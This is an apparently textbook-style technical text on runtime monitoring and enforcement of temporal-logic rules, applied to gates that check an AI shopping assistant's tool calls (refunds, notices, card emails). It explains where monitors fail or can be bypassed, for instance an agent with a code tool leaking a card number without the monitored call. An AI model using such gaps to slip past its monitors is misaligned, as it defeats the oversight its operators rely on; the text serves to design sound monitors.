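Step 2 of the machine construction detects the conflict, since an automaton state that requires both conditions accepts no trace and gets no mark. A simplifier can use the same test by translating the current formula and its negation into Büchi automata and checking whether either accepts nothing. Amjad and colleagues describe this as simple but slow, and it brings back much of the work that progression was meant to avoid. Tool builders mostly use quick simplification at every step instead, which also limits the formula's growth. Two teams report that this keeps formulas manageable in most practical cases, though Grigore Roşu and Klaus Havelund warn that some formulas still grow exponentially.

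### An unfinished run is not a finished one

LTL also has a version for traces that end, in which F notify means that a notice comes before the end. Applying this version to the calls so far gives a yes or no, but it treats the run as if it had just ended, so anything the assistant has not done yet counts as something it failed to do.

The run `verify, refund, notify, finish` satisfies all four of the shop's rules. The table shows the values of three of them when a program evaluates each prefix as if it were a finished trace.

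| Calls so far | R2 and R3, as if finished | R4, as if finished | All three in LTL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify` | True | False | Undecided |
| `verify, refund` | False | False | Undecided |
| `verify, refund, notify` | True | True | Undecided |
| `verify, refund, notify, finish` | True | True | Undecided |

A *gate* is a monitor that allows or blocks each call before it takes effect. A gate that uses this evaluation blocks any call after which the value would be false. Under R2 it allows `verify` but blocks `refund`, because no notice has followed the refund. The notice can only come after the refund, so the assistant can never issue a refund. The same happens under R3, even though R3 is a safety property and gives the assistant three calls in which to send the notice. Under R4 (a `notify` at some point, and never `email_card`), the gate accepts only `notify` as the first call, so it blocks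 the opening `verify`. A gate that blocks only when the LTL3 verdict is false allows every call in the run.

With R1 the error is the opposite. After a single `notify`, R1 is true of the finished trace, although its LTL3 verdict is undecided. A monitor that stops checking once a rule is true would then miss an unverified refund on the next call. A gate that keeps checking handles R1 correctly, since R1 becomes false at exactly the right call. A team that tests its gate only on rules of the form "not this before that" will therefore not notice the mistake.

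### The size of an exact monitor

A Büchi automaton can be exponentially larger than its formula, and determinising it can cause a second exponential increase. A monitor for a formula of length *n* may therefore need 2^(2^O(*n*)) states. Kupferman and Vardi proved that some safety formulas require a doubly exponential number.

Their hard case translates into a rule about one-time codes of *k* bits. The first time the assistant announces a new code, the code that follows must be one it has never sent. If it has already sent all 2^*k* codes, the announcement alone makes a violation certain, because no unused code is left. To detect this, the machine must distinguish every possible set of used codes. With ten-bit codes, there are 1,024 codes and 2^1024 sets. A formula of length *n*, roughly *k*², can express the rule, so the machine needs at least 2 to the power 2^Ω(√*n*) states.

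The problem is easier than the number of states suggests. A program that computes states as needed only has to store the current one, and a set of ten-bit codes fits into 1,024 bits. Common rules also need far fewer states than the bound allows. The monitor for R1 has three, and Chen and colleagues' tool classified all 97 formulas in the pattern catalogue in very little time.

A small monitor can meet the usual definition of a monitor and still be nearly useless, as Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2015) show in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*. The definition requires only that the verdicts be correct and that some verdict always remain reachable. For the rule "R1 holds, and the assistant never calls `email_card`", a two-state machine that checks only for `email_card` satisfies the definition but never reports an unverified refund. The LTL3 construction rules out such machines because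 its monitor must report every bad prefix.

### Cheaper monitors that report late or never

Kupferman and Vardi looked for a way to avoid the second exponential. They call a bad prefix *informative* if its events are enough to show the violation without reasoning about possible futures. More exactly, a prefix is informative if one can go through it position by position, listing what the negated formula still requires at each point, and have no requirements left when the prefix ends. For R1, the prefix `notify, refund` is informative because it contains an unverified refund. For the two departments' conflicting rules, the prefix `email_card` is not informative, because the violation follows only from the fact that F notify and G ¬notify cannot both hold.

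Checking whether a given prefix is informative takes time proportional to the length of the prefix times the length of the formula. A monitor that reports only informative prefixes is therefore cheap, but how well it works depends on the way the author wrote the rule. Kupferman and Vardi sort safety formulas into three kinds:

| Kind of safety formula | Informative prefixes | What the cheap monitor does |
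|---|---|---|
| Intentionally safe | Every bad prefix is informative | Reports each violation at once |
| Accidentally safe | Every violating trace has an informative bad prefix, but some bad prefixes are not informative | Reports each violation, sometimes late |
| Pathologically safe | Some violating trace has no informative prefix | Misses some violations altogether |

An example of the middle kind is G(*p* ∨ (X *q* ∧ X ¬*q*)), which means the same as G *p* because the next event cannot both satisfy *q* and not satisfy it. The lightweight monitor can report a violation only after it sees one more event after *p* fails. The conflicting departments' rule is pathologically safe. The lightweight monitor reports the violation one call late on `email_card, notify` and never reports it on `email_card, finish, finish, …`.

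The kind matters more for a gate than for the application Kupferman and Vardi had in mind, which was checking a model of a system before running it. In that setting, one informative prefix for each violating trace is enough to reveal the fault. A gate has to stop the call that completes the shortest bad prefix, so a report one call later is too late.

Kupferman and Vardi expected accidentally and pathologically safe formulas to be rare in practice because they are needlessly complicated. That seems right for a rule that one person writes carefully, but less certain for a long list of rules from several authors, who may contradict each other unintentionally. Kupferman and Vardi also proved that no formula that passes Sistla's test of form is pathologically safe, even if the test allows W as well as G and X. R1 and R3 both pass this wider test. Deciding whether any other safety formula is pathologically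 safe is PSPACE-complete, so it can be done with memory polynomial in the formula's length.

### Deciding which class a formula belongs to

An engineer may want to know whether a rule is a safety property before building a monitor for it. Sistla showed that this question is also PSPACE-complete. The method starts from the Büchi automaton for the formula, deletes every state from which it accepts nothing, and makes all the remaining states accepting. The new automaton accepts the safety closure, the set of all traces without a bad prefix. The formula is a safety formula exactly when every trace in the closure satisfies it.

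Deciding whether a formula is a liveness property is harder. Diekert and colleagues prove that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the formula. Their proof uses formulas about prefixes that record the whole computation of a machine with exponentially large memory. A trace that begins with such a record complies only if the events it repeats forever point to a mistake in the record. A record that contains a mistake therefore has a continuation that complies, while a record of a correct and successful computation has none and is a bad prefix. Deciding whether the formula is a liveness property thus amounts to deciding whether the machine can succeed.

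This result refuted the belief that liveness could be decided in PSPACE. Bauer's theorem that deciding monitorability is PSPACE-complete relied on that belief for its upper bound, so only the lower bound, PSPACE-hardness, still stands. A method using exponential memory solves the problem, but nobody has closed the gap between the two bounds. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) still give the same bounds. Bauer had told Diekert and colleagues in 2012 that the published proofs about liveness were not convincing.

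### Events that carry data

So far the assistant has had five possible calls. Real calls carry data, such as the customer and amount for a refund, so the number of different events is unlimited. A spending cap also needs counting. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies policies for an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. One caps the total transferred to any recipient in a day, and another forbids sending anything after the user has revoked access. Both are safety properties. Ray's monitors extend finite machines with data registers and counters, including separate counters for each recipient.

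Ray asks whether a tool can determine in advance that such a policy is *non-trivial*, meaning that it has at least one bad prefix. A policy without one never blocks anything, and its author has probably made a mistake. An LTL formula is non-trivial exactly when it is not a liveness property, and a program can check this given enough memory. Ray proved that no program can check non-triviality for every policy that uses two counters it can raise, lower and test for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. If the policy's "bad" state stands for the program halting, the policy has a bad prefix exactly when the program halts, and no general method can decide that.

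The result concerns analysis done before the system runs. A monitor can still run such a policy by updating the policy's counters at each call and checking for the bad state. But the person who wrote the policy may never find out whether it could block anything.

Ray also describes a restricted class of policies for which the question is in PSPACE. Counters can only go up, and a policy can compare them only with fixed numbers. Each call names one recipient and can change only that recipient's counters and a fixed set of overall totals. The analysis is finite because a counter's exact value no longer matters once it has passed the largest number in any comparison. A breach of a per-recipient limit also involves only one recipient, so the analysis can follow one and ignore the rest. The class covers spending caps, quotas, a ban on sending after revocation, and rules that require authentication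 before access. Daily limits need a trusted clock to attach the date to each call.

The rule "Refund no customer more than 200 pounds a day" fits these restrictions, but "Refund no customer more than that customer has paid" does not, because it compares two running totals. Each total only goes up, but their difference can go up and down, and Ray warns that such comparisons can bring back the full power of counters that decrease.

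## What can a monitor enforce if it can only stop the system?

A monitor that can only stop the system can enforce safety properties and nothing else. Schneider proved this in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) for mechanisms that watch a running system, called the *target*, and terminate it when its next step would break a rule. Schneider called this *execution monitoring*. Firewalls and operating system access checks are examples. Such a monitor works only from the steps the target has taken and the one it is about to take, without information about what the target will do later or could have done instead. Compilers and theorem provers are not execution monitors because they analyse a program's text to draw conclusions about all its runs. Tools that rewrite a program before it starts are not execution monitors either.

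### Three conditions that lead to safety

Schneider defines a policy broadly as any condition on the whole set of runs that a target can produce. The way an execution monitor works imposes three restrictions on the policies it can enforce. Let *P* be the policy, *S* the set of the target's runs, and *p*(σ) the test that the monitor applies to a single run σ. Runs may be finite or infinite, and σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of σ.

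1. **The policy judges single runs.** *P*(*S*) holds if and only if *p*(σ) holds for every σ in *S*. The monitor watches one run and can't compare it with others.
2. **A rejected prefix stays rejected.** If *p*(τ) fails for a finite run τ, then *p*(τσ) fails for every continuation σ. The target might stop right after τ, so the monitor can't let τ through in the hope that later steps will repair it.
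3. **Every rejection comes after finitely many steps.** If *p*(σ) fails, then *p*(σ[..*i*]) fails for some *i*. Otherwise the monitor would never have a moment at which to stop the target.

If a run breaks the policy, the test rejects some finite prefix of it (by the third condition) and every continuation of that prefix (by the second). That prefix is therefore a bad prefix. Every violating run has one, so the policy is a safety property.

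R2 (a `notify` eventually follows every `refund`) can't meet all three conditions. If the test rejects the one-call run `refund`, it must also reject `refund, notify`, which complies with R2. If it accepts `refund` and every longer prefix without a `notify`, it never rejects the infinite run in which `notify` never follows.

### A security automaton at work

Schneider specified enforceable policies with *security automata*, which have states and transitions but no accepting states. A security automaton rejects a run as soon as its current state has no transition for the next step. The automaton for R1 in the previous section rejected runs this way, because its *waiting* state had no transition for `refund`.

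Schneider's example is a rule for downloaded programs, which must not send messages after they have read a file. The automaton starts in the state *no file read*. A `FileRead` takes it to the state *file read*, and any other step leaves it where it is. In *file read*, every step except `Send` leaves it there, and `Send` has no transition. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and consults it before each step. Here is what happens when a program attempts `Send, FileRead, Compute, Send`:

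| Next step | Current state | Transition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Send` | *no file read* | Stay | The message goes out |
| `FileRead` | *no file read* | Move to *file read* | The program reads the file |
| `Compute` | *file read* | Stay | The program continues |
| `Send` | *file read* | None | The monitor terminates the program before it sends |

### Payment without service

Another of Schneider's automata concerns a seller of services. Once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except serve that customer. If the seller tries to do anything else first, the monitor stops the system.

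The automaton does not guarantee that a customer who pays gets the service, because the seller can stop. A rule that guaranteed service after payment would have the same form as R2, so it would not be a safety property.

The shop could treat refunds the same way, with a rule that after a `refund` the assistant may make no other call until it has called `notify`. An assistant with more work to do would then have to send the notice first. But if the assistant crashed between the refund and the notice, the customer would never hear about the refund, and the monitor would have no call to block.

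### Blocking more than the rule requires

The shop could still guarantee R2 by blocking every `refund`, because then no notice is ever due. The monitor would then be enforcing G ¬refund, a safety property stricter than R2. Schneider's result rules out a monitor that enforces exactly R2, but not one that enforces a stricter safety property.

Extra blocking can never break a safety rule, because it only cuts the run short, and every prefix of a compliant run also complies. A monitor that blocks every call therefore enforces R1 and R3. It also enforces R2, but the assistant can do nothing for the customers. Blocking every call doesn't enforce R4 (a `notify` at some point, and never `email_card`), because the assistant never sends a notice.

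A useful definition of enforcement has to exclude the monitor that blocks everything. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), require two things of an effective monitor:

- *Soundness*: whatever the monitor lets out complies with the rule.
- *Transparency*: the monitor leaves compliant runs unchanged, or at least replaces them only with equivalent ones.

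Blocking everything is sound but not transparent. Strict transparency requires compliant runs to stay exactly as they are, so the monitor must allow the calls so far whenever some continuation of them complies, since the run might turn out to be that one. Soundness requires it to step in once no continuation complies. Together, the two requirements mean that it must step in at exactly the call that completes the shortest bad prefix.

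The same reasoning gives a second proof that only safety properties are enforceable. If a rule is not a safety property, some violating run has no bad prefix. Every finite part of that run could still belong to a compliant run, so a transparent monitor must let each part through, and in the end the whole violation gets out. Ray proves a version of this for gates on AI agents' tool calls. The example is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Once the gate allows `pay`, it can't take the money back, but blocking `pay` would spoil the compliant run `pay, confirm`. Letting the gate replace a call with a different one doesn't enlarge the class of enforceable rules. (A monitor that can hold a call back and release it later has more options.)

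Ray also considers gates that depend on a fallible judge, such as a model that decides whether an email contains personal data. An engineer can calibrate such a gate on examples to limit the share of violations it misses. But if the judge is poor, the gate may have to block everything to meet the limit, and Ray calls such a guarantee vacuous. Ray therefore also measures how often a gate alters compliant actions.

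### Stopping the run or refusing one call

Schneider considered an alternative to terminating the run at a forbidden step, in which the monitor notifies the target of the problem and lets it try another step. Monitors that may use either response can enforce the same policies as monitors that only terminate. A monitor that always had to let the target continue could enforce fewer policies, because under some policies a run can reach a point where no next step is acceptable.

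Gates for AI agents often refuse only the offending call and let the run continue. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends each proposed call and works out the state it would lead to. If the policy forbids that state, the monitor discards the call and sends the agent feedback so it can recover. This is much more convenient for the user than losing the whole run, but it doesn't make R2 enforceable.

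### Several monitors at once

If several monitors watch the same target and each can stop it, together they enforce the conjunction of their rules. An owner can therefore write a long policy as a list of simple safety rules, with a separate monitor for each. Schneider adds that different parts of a system can then enforce different rules. If every event relevant to a rule occurs on one computer, that computer can enforce the rule alone, without sending messages to other computers.

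Conflicting rules, like those of the two departments, can still leave the target stuck. If one safety rule requires the call after every `refund` to be `notify` and another requires it to be `verify`, separate monitors allow the refund and then together block every possible next call. In Schneider's setting this is not a violation, because a run that stops after `refund` breaks neither rule. A single monitor built from both rules, with traces required to be infinite, would block the refund itself.

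### Safety properties that a monitor still cannot enforce

Schneider's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. One reason is that the monitor must also be able to compute its test, which Schneider left implicit. Mahesh Viswanathan added this as a fourth condition, requiring that an algorithm can decide *p*(σ) for every finite run σ. For example, the rule "never start a program that would run for ever" is a safety property, because a single call is enough to break it. But no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt, so no monitor can block exactly the forbidden calls.

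*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) shows why the fourth condition is needed. In the paper's model, the first event of every run contains the target's program text. A test that did not have to be computable could read the text and immediately reject any program that might not halt. The requirement that a program eventually halt would then meet all three of Schneider's conditions, even though it is a standard example of liveness.

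Monitors can still enforce some rules that no analysis can decide in advance. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a rule against writing to a disk's boot sector. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever write there, but a monitor can stop the program when it is about to.

One way around the computability limit is to have a program's supplier prove that the program complies, so the recipient only has to check the proof. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies this idea to agents' tool calls, using a gate that checks a supplied proof.

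A monitor is also limited by its memory. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a variable must at every step equal the sum of all its earlier values. The sum can grow without bound, so no fixed amount of memory is enough. Schneider expected practical policies to need only modest storage. Philip Fong studied monitors with much less memory, including some that record which events have occurred but not their order or number. Such a monitor can enforce R1, because it only has to record whether a `verify` has occurred. It can't enforce "no more than two refunds", because its memory is the same after one refund as after two.

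These limits don't affect rules written in LTL, whose monitors are finite machines.

### The stopped run has to comply too

Hamlen and colleagues found that a monitor may also be unable to enforce a safety property when its own intervention counts as part of the run. For example, the rule that the assistant must not `finish` before it has called `notify` is a safety property, and its bad prefixes are easy to recognise. But if stopping the assistant counts as a `finish`, a monitor that stops it for trying to finish too early causes the violation it was meant to prevent. For the same reason, the monitor can't enforce the rule "never terminate" by stopping the assistant.

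A monitor may also detect a violation too late to prevent it. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. The service can ignore an announcement, but it can't take the resource back or halt a program that is using it. A monitor can easily detect that a program has used the resource after giving it up, but by then a second program may be using it. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, when a program announces that it has finished, whether that program might use the resource again, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

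Ligatti and colleagues nevertheless showed exactly which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only stop the target, again under the strict version of transparency. A rule is enforceable if and only if it is a safety property, the empty run complies with it, and an algorithm can decide whether any given finite run complies. This is compatible with Hamlen and colleagues' findings because the two teams represent stopping differently. Hamlen and colleagues treat termination as an event that a rule can forbid, which makes "never terminate" a safety property. Ligatti and colleagues treat a stopped run as a finite run, so "never terminate" rejects all finite runs and is a liveness property.

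The condition about the empty run excludes only one computable safety property, the one that forbids every run. Any safety property that allows a run also allows that run's prefixes, including the empty run. A monitor can't enforce the property that forbids every run, because even stopping the target before its first step leaves the empty run, which is also forbidden. Hamlen and colleagues note that an analysis done beforehand can enforce it by rejecting every program before it starts.

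The rule "The first call is `verify`" is a safety property of infinite traces, but not when finite runs also count, because the empty run breaks it and a later call to `verify` can still satisfy it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this point about rules of the same form. A monitor can block any other first call, but it can't make the assistant start. The paper also extends the theory to events that a monitor can observe but not prevent, such as clock ticks.

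### Protecting the monitor

All these results assume that the target can't interfere with the monitor. Schneider requires that the monitor receive every relevant step and that the target be unable to alter the automaton's state or transitions. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents and takes Schneider's result as its theoretical limit. Its design treats both the agent and the text that steers it as untrusted, so the software that hosts the agent observes the calls.

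The events named in a rule also have to cover every action the rule is meant to govern. The automaton for `Send` and `FileRead` prevents leaks only if `Send` includes every way to send a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may lie deep inside the target. If the shop gave its assistant a tool for running code, the assistant could email a card number without calling `email_card`, and the monitor would enforce G ¬email_card without preventing the leak.

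### Policies that compare runs

Schneider's first condition excludes policies that no single run can break. The most important of these concern information flow, which is what an observer can learn about a secret from a system's behaviour. Whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the system would have output if the secret had been different, which a monitor watching one run cannot see.

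Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, illustrate this with a system that holds a secret bit and randomly outputs 0, 1 or the secret. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If the runs whose output differs from the secret are removed, the system always outputs the secret and breaks the policy, although every remaining run was also a run of the original system. A test of single runs therefore cannot accept all the runs of the original system and reject one of the new system's. A monitor that blocked every output different from the secret would create this leak.

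Clarkson and Schneider call policies of this wider kind *hyperproperties*. A hyperproperty is a set of allowed *sets* of traces, so whether a system satisfies it depends on all the system's runs together. One example that doesn't involve secrets is the requirement that the mean response time over all runs be at most one second. This is not a property, because a slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast. It would be a property if the limit applied to the mean within each run.

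A monitor can prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter safety rule, such as "no `Send` after `FileRead`". A program that sends nothing after reading a file can't put the file's contents in a message. The rule also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file, so the monitor is transparent for this rule but not for the intended policy.

Rewriting the program can sometimes avoid this problem. Hamlen and colleagues consider a directory containing a file whose existence must stay secret. The policy requires an untrusted program to behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. No monitor can enforce this, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file. But a tool can rewrite the program so that every listing of the directory omits the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it. The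 tool does not need to determine which programs would have broken the policy.

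## Can a monitor enforce liveness by holding back or inserting actions?

A monitor can enforce R2 (a `notify` eventually follows every `refund`) if it can hold each refund back until the assistant sends the notice. Schneider's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only monitors that must either let each step through at once or intervene. Ligatti and colleagues modelled monitors that can delay, drop and add actions as *edit automata*, and worked out what else these monitors can enforce.

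### Edit automata

An edit automaton reads the actions that the target attempts, but only the automaton's own output takes effect. At each step it looks at its current state and the next attempted action, and does one of two things:

- It *suppresses* the action, which removes it from the input without any output.
- It *inserts* an action of its own into the output and leaves the attempted action waiting.

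Other responses combine these two. To allow a call, the automaton inserts a copy of it and then suppresses the original. To stop the target, it suppresses every call from then on. To delay a call, it suppresses and records the call, then inserts it later. In the meantime, it makes the call appear to have succeeded so that the target keeps running. The automaton may have infinitely many states, so it can record any number of calls.

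### Renewal properties

Ligatti and colleagues consider finite runs as well as infinite ones, so a rule must also define which finite runs comply. Under R2, a finite run complies if every `refund` is eventually followed by a `notify`. The runs `verify` and `verify, refund, notify` comply, but `verify, refund` does not. A prefix is *valid* if it would comply as a finished run.

A gate that tests prefixes this way blocks every refund, as the shop's example showed. A monitor that can hold calls can safely use the same test, because it responds to an invalid prefix by holding the call instead of blocking it.

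A rule is an *infinite renewal property* if an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are valid. R2 meets this condition:

- Suppose an infinite run complies with R2. If it contains infinitely many notices, every prefix that ends in a `notify` is valid. If it contains only finitely many, no refund follows the last one, so every prefix from there on is valid.
- Suppose an infinite run violates R2. Then some refund has no later notice, and every prefix that includes this refund is invalid. Only finitely many prefixes are left.

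Every safety property is also a renewal property, because all prefixes of a compliant run are valid, and once a violating run reaches a bad prefix, none of its later prefixes are valid. If every run of a system ends, every rule is a renewal property.

Mixed properties can also qualify. R4 (call `notify` at some point and never call `email_card`) fails only because the empty run breaks it, so a monitor that lets no calls through already violates the rule. An owner can fix this by applying R4 only to runs that contain at least one call. Ligatti and colleagues use the same restriction in a rule that requires every non-empty run to eventually perform an audit.

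### Holding the refund until the notice arrives

Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can enforce any renewal property that the empty run satisfies, provided an algorithm can decide whether a given finite run complies. Whenever the target attempts a call, the monitor does the following:

1. It adds the call to the end of the held calls.
2. It checks whether the calls released so far, followed by all the held calls, form a valid prefix.
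3. If they do, it releases the held calls in order. Otherwise it keeps holding them.

Here is the monitor for R2 on a run in which the assistant checks the customer's identity again before sending the notice:

| Attempted call | Released | Still held |
|---|---|---|
| `verify` | `verify` | Nothing |
| `refund` | Nothing | `refund` |
| `verify` | Nothing | `refund, verify` |
| `notify` | `refund, verify, notify` | Nothing |
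| `finish` | `finish` | Nothing |

On every compliant infinite run, the monitor outputs the same calls in the same order, only later, because valid prefixes keep occurring and the monitor releases all held calls at each one. On a violating run, the output stops at the last valid prefix. The monitor is therefore sound and transparent, as long as transparency concerns only which calls go out and not when.

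The buffering monitor can enforce R2 even though no monitor can reach a verdict on R2. A verdict would have to hold for every possible continuation, but the buffering monitor only has to check whether the calls it is about to release already comply.

If the assistant never sends the notice, the monitor never releases the refund. Every later call waits behind the refund, including calls for other customers, so on the run `verify, refund, finish, finish, …` the monitor releases only the opening `verify`. R2 holds because the refund that would trigger it never took place, but the customer gets neither the money nor the notice. That suits an owner who worries about unexplained payments but not one who wants customers to get their money.

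A monitor can bring about the good event by inserting calls. It could add a `notify` straight after every `refund`, and R2 would then hold whatever the assistant did. But the compliant run `refund, notify` would become `refund, notify, notify`, so this monitor is transparent only if the shop regards a second notice as harmless. The monitor must also be able to make the call. For example, it can't complete an exchange of signed documents if it lacks one party's private key.

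### Rules that buffering cannot enforce

The rule that every run must end is a liveness property but not a renewal property. An endless run violates the rule, but it has infinitely many valid prefixes because every finite run complies. A buffering monitor would release each call immediately and let the endless run through.

The opposite rule, that a run must never end, is also a liveness property, and the monitor can't enforce it either. Every finite run breaks this rule, so a compliant infinite run has no valid finite prefix. The monitor would hold back every call forever, and its empty output would break the rule.

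A more practical failure arises if the shop wants a separate notice for each customer. Suppose the assistant works through customers A, B, C and so on in this order:

refund A, refund B, notify A, refund C, notify B, refund D, notify C, …

Every customer gets a notice, but at least one is always waiting from the first call onwards. The only valid prefix is the empty one, so the monitor never releases anything. Ligatti and colleagues found this problem in rules about opening and closing resources, where it can occur with just two resources. A monitor with a separate buffer for each customer could release A's refund and notice together while holding back B's refund. This changes the order of the calls, so the monitor is transparent only if the order of calls for different customers doesn't matter.

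If compliant runs must come out unchanged, edit automata can enforce only renewal properties, with one exception. When only one compliant continuation remains and the monitor can compute it, the monitor can ignore the target and output the rest of the run itself.

### Buffers with limited memory

The assistant can make any number of calls between a refund and its notice, so the monitor for R2 may need an arbitrarily large buffer. In *Security policies enforcement using finite and pushdown edit automata*, Beauquier, Cohen and Lanotte (2013) showed that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some of the rules that ordinary finite automata can recognise, and that an algorithm can decide which ones.

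*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) states the condition for the automaton that recognises a rule's compliant finite runs: every cycle must contain an accepting state, leaving aside states from which compliance is impossible. R2 fails this condition because its automaton accepts in the state *settled* but not in *owing*, and a `verify` leads from *owing* back to *owing*. The assistant can repeat that loop any number of times, and the monitor must later release exactly as many `verify` calls, which it cannot count with a fixed number of states. The condition is easier to meet for the industrial controllers the paper is about, because they repeat a short cycle of reading sensors and sending commands.

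A monitor can also use a buffer of fixed size and discard calls when the buffer is full. In Shankar, Rollet and colleagues' *Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement*, the monitor may discard held calls only if the rule's automaton reaches the same state without them, and it must discard as few as possible. It then reports that it has entered a degraded mode, because a compliant run may now lose some of its calls.

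Suppose the buffer has room for three calls and holds `refund, verify, verify`. Under R2 the monitor can discard a `verify` to make room. But R2's automaton also reaches the same state after two refunds as after one. If the buffer holds `refund, refund, verify`, the method permits the monitor to discard a refund that the shop owes a customer. R2 would still hold, because it applies only to refunds that happen.

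### Calls that cannot wait

Buffering works only if the target can continue without the real effect of its call. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't feign sending an email, wait for the target to receive a reply, and then suppress the email. A monitor also can't delay a call whose effect depends on when it happens. In *Using Edit Automata for Rewriting-Based Security Enforcement*, Ould-Slimane, Mejri and Adi object more generally that feigning actions usually makes a program depart from its specification.

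The shop could easily run into this problem if `refund` returned a payment reference that the notice had to quote. The monitor would hold the refund until the assistant sent the notice, but the assistant couldn't write the notice until the refund returned the reference. If the monitor made up a reference, the customer would receive a false one. The monitor could instead reply that the refund is queued, but then the notice would lack the reference.

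Shankar and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that a delay does not affect later events. They consider this reasonable for many networks and for components of autonomous vehicles. The assumption is less reasonable for an AI agent that reads the result of each call before choosing the next.

Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, therefore sort actions by what a monitor can do with them:

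| Kind of action | Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor insert it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
| Suppressible | Yes | No | Sending an email |
| Insertable | No | Yes | A pause before handling a request |
| Observable | No | No | A clock tick |

To delay an action, the monitor must be able to block it and insert it later. Khoury and Hallé therefore add to the definition of renewal the condition that every action between one valid prefix and the next must be controllable. This gives Ligatti and colleagues' result when all actions are controllable, and buffering is impossible when none are.

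The right entry for an action also depends on the tool. Khoury and Hallé treat email as an action that a monitor can block but not insert. But if the shop's email tool puts messages in an outbox, a monitor can hold them there and send them later.

### When every call is final

Ray assumes that calls take effect immediately and cannot be undone. A gate must allow, block or replace each proposed call based on that call and the calls that have already taken effect. Ray's version of transparency is also stricter. If the proposed run complies, the calls that take effect must match the proposed ones *at every step*, so the gate may not delay a compliant call.

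According to Ray's Theorem 1, such a gate can enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's machinery can recognise which prefixes are not bad. Ray calls these prefixes "good", although some of their continuations may violate the rule. The theorem covers any rule that allows at least one trace. The machinery is a finite machine with registers and counters, plus yes-or-no answers from outside to a fixed list of questions, such as whether an email contains personal data. Ray assumes these answers are correct. For gates that can run any algorithm, the recognition condition is that some algorithm can decide whether a prefix is bad.

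Ray's Proposition 1 illustrates why rules other than safety properties are out of reach, using the rule that a `confirm` must eventually follow every `pay`:

1. The assistant proposes `pay`. The run may turn out to be `pay, confirm`, which complies, so transparency requires the gate to allow the payment.
2. The assistant then does nothing that has an outside effect. A `confirm` could still come at any time, so no violation is certain.
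3. If the `confirm` never comes, the run has broken the rule. The gate could have prevented this only by blocking the payment in step 1, when the run looked exactly like a compliant one.

The argument extends to every rule that is not a safety property, as it does for monitors that can only stop the target. Any such rule has at least one violating trace with no bad prefix, and the gate must let that trace through.

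Randomizing the gate doesn't help. A transparent gate must allow every call of a compliant trace with probability one, so it also allows every call of such a violating trace with probability one.

Replacing calls doesn't help either. If the gate replaces `pay` with a call that has a different effect, it alters the compliant run `pay, confirm`. If it replaces `pay` with an equivalent payment, the money still leaves the account. Replacement can still make a gate less disruptive, for example by removing a card number from an email that the gate would otherwise block.

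Ray's formal definition of soundness requires only that no bad prefix take effect. Liveness rules have no bad prefixes, so by that definition a gate that allows everything would enforce every liveness rule. The argument about `pay` and `confirm` needs a stronger requirement, that the whole run comply, and with it the theorem holds.

An edit automaton can enforce the payment rule by holding `pay` until the `confirm` arrives, so Ray's gates enforce strictly fewer rules than edit automata. Edit automata can enforce more because they can delay actions. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker's *More Enforceable Security Policies*, an earlier paper on edit automata, required monitors to release compliant actions without delay. Under that requirement, even edit automata could enforce only safety properties if the target might attempt any sequence of actions. Ligatti and colleagues later dropped the requirement,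 which allowed their monitors to enforce rules like R2.

Knowing more about the target program can also help a monitor enforce liveness. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker describe programs that acquire a resource, use it at most twice and always release it. A monitor can limit such a program to one use by dropping the second and letting the program continue to the release. Stopping the program at the second use would leave the resource locked.

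### Which of an agent's actions can wait?

A monitor can therefore enforce R2 if the refund tool can hold refunds, because it can then release each one with its notice. If the tool pays out immediately, no gate can enforce R2 without also blocking compliant runs.

Buffering is consistent with the theorems about safety. If held calls take effect only in batches, "never release a batch that leaves a refund without a notice" is a safety rule about batches, because releasing a single bad batch breaks it. The monitor can recognise a bad batch before releasing it.

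The same applies to other tools:

| Agent's action | Can a monitor hold it? | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an email as a draft | Yes, until something sends the draft | Any reply |
| Changing records in an open database transaction | Yes, until the transaction commits | Other programs' use of the changes |
| Preparing a bank transfer for later release | Yes, until the release | The recipient's money |
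| Sending a message | No | – |
| Completing a bank transfer | No | – |

Database transactions, in which either all the changes take effect or none do, are the closest match to an edit automaton. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker model a market on this pattern, in which agents must pay for the apples they take. If an agent pays first, the monitor holds the payment while the agent browses, and releases it once the agent takes the number of apples it paid for. If an agent takes apples and doesn't pay immediately, the monitor issues a warning and aborts the transaction. This monitor is sound but not strictly transparent, because it reorders the actions in some compliant runs.

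The shop's refund and notice are harder to combine because separate systems handle them, a payment service and a mail server. If the refund goes through and the mail server then fails, the monitor has to keep trying to send the notice. Sending the notice first would not satisfy R2, and the customer might hear about a refund that then fails.

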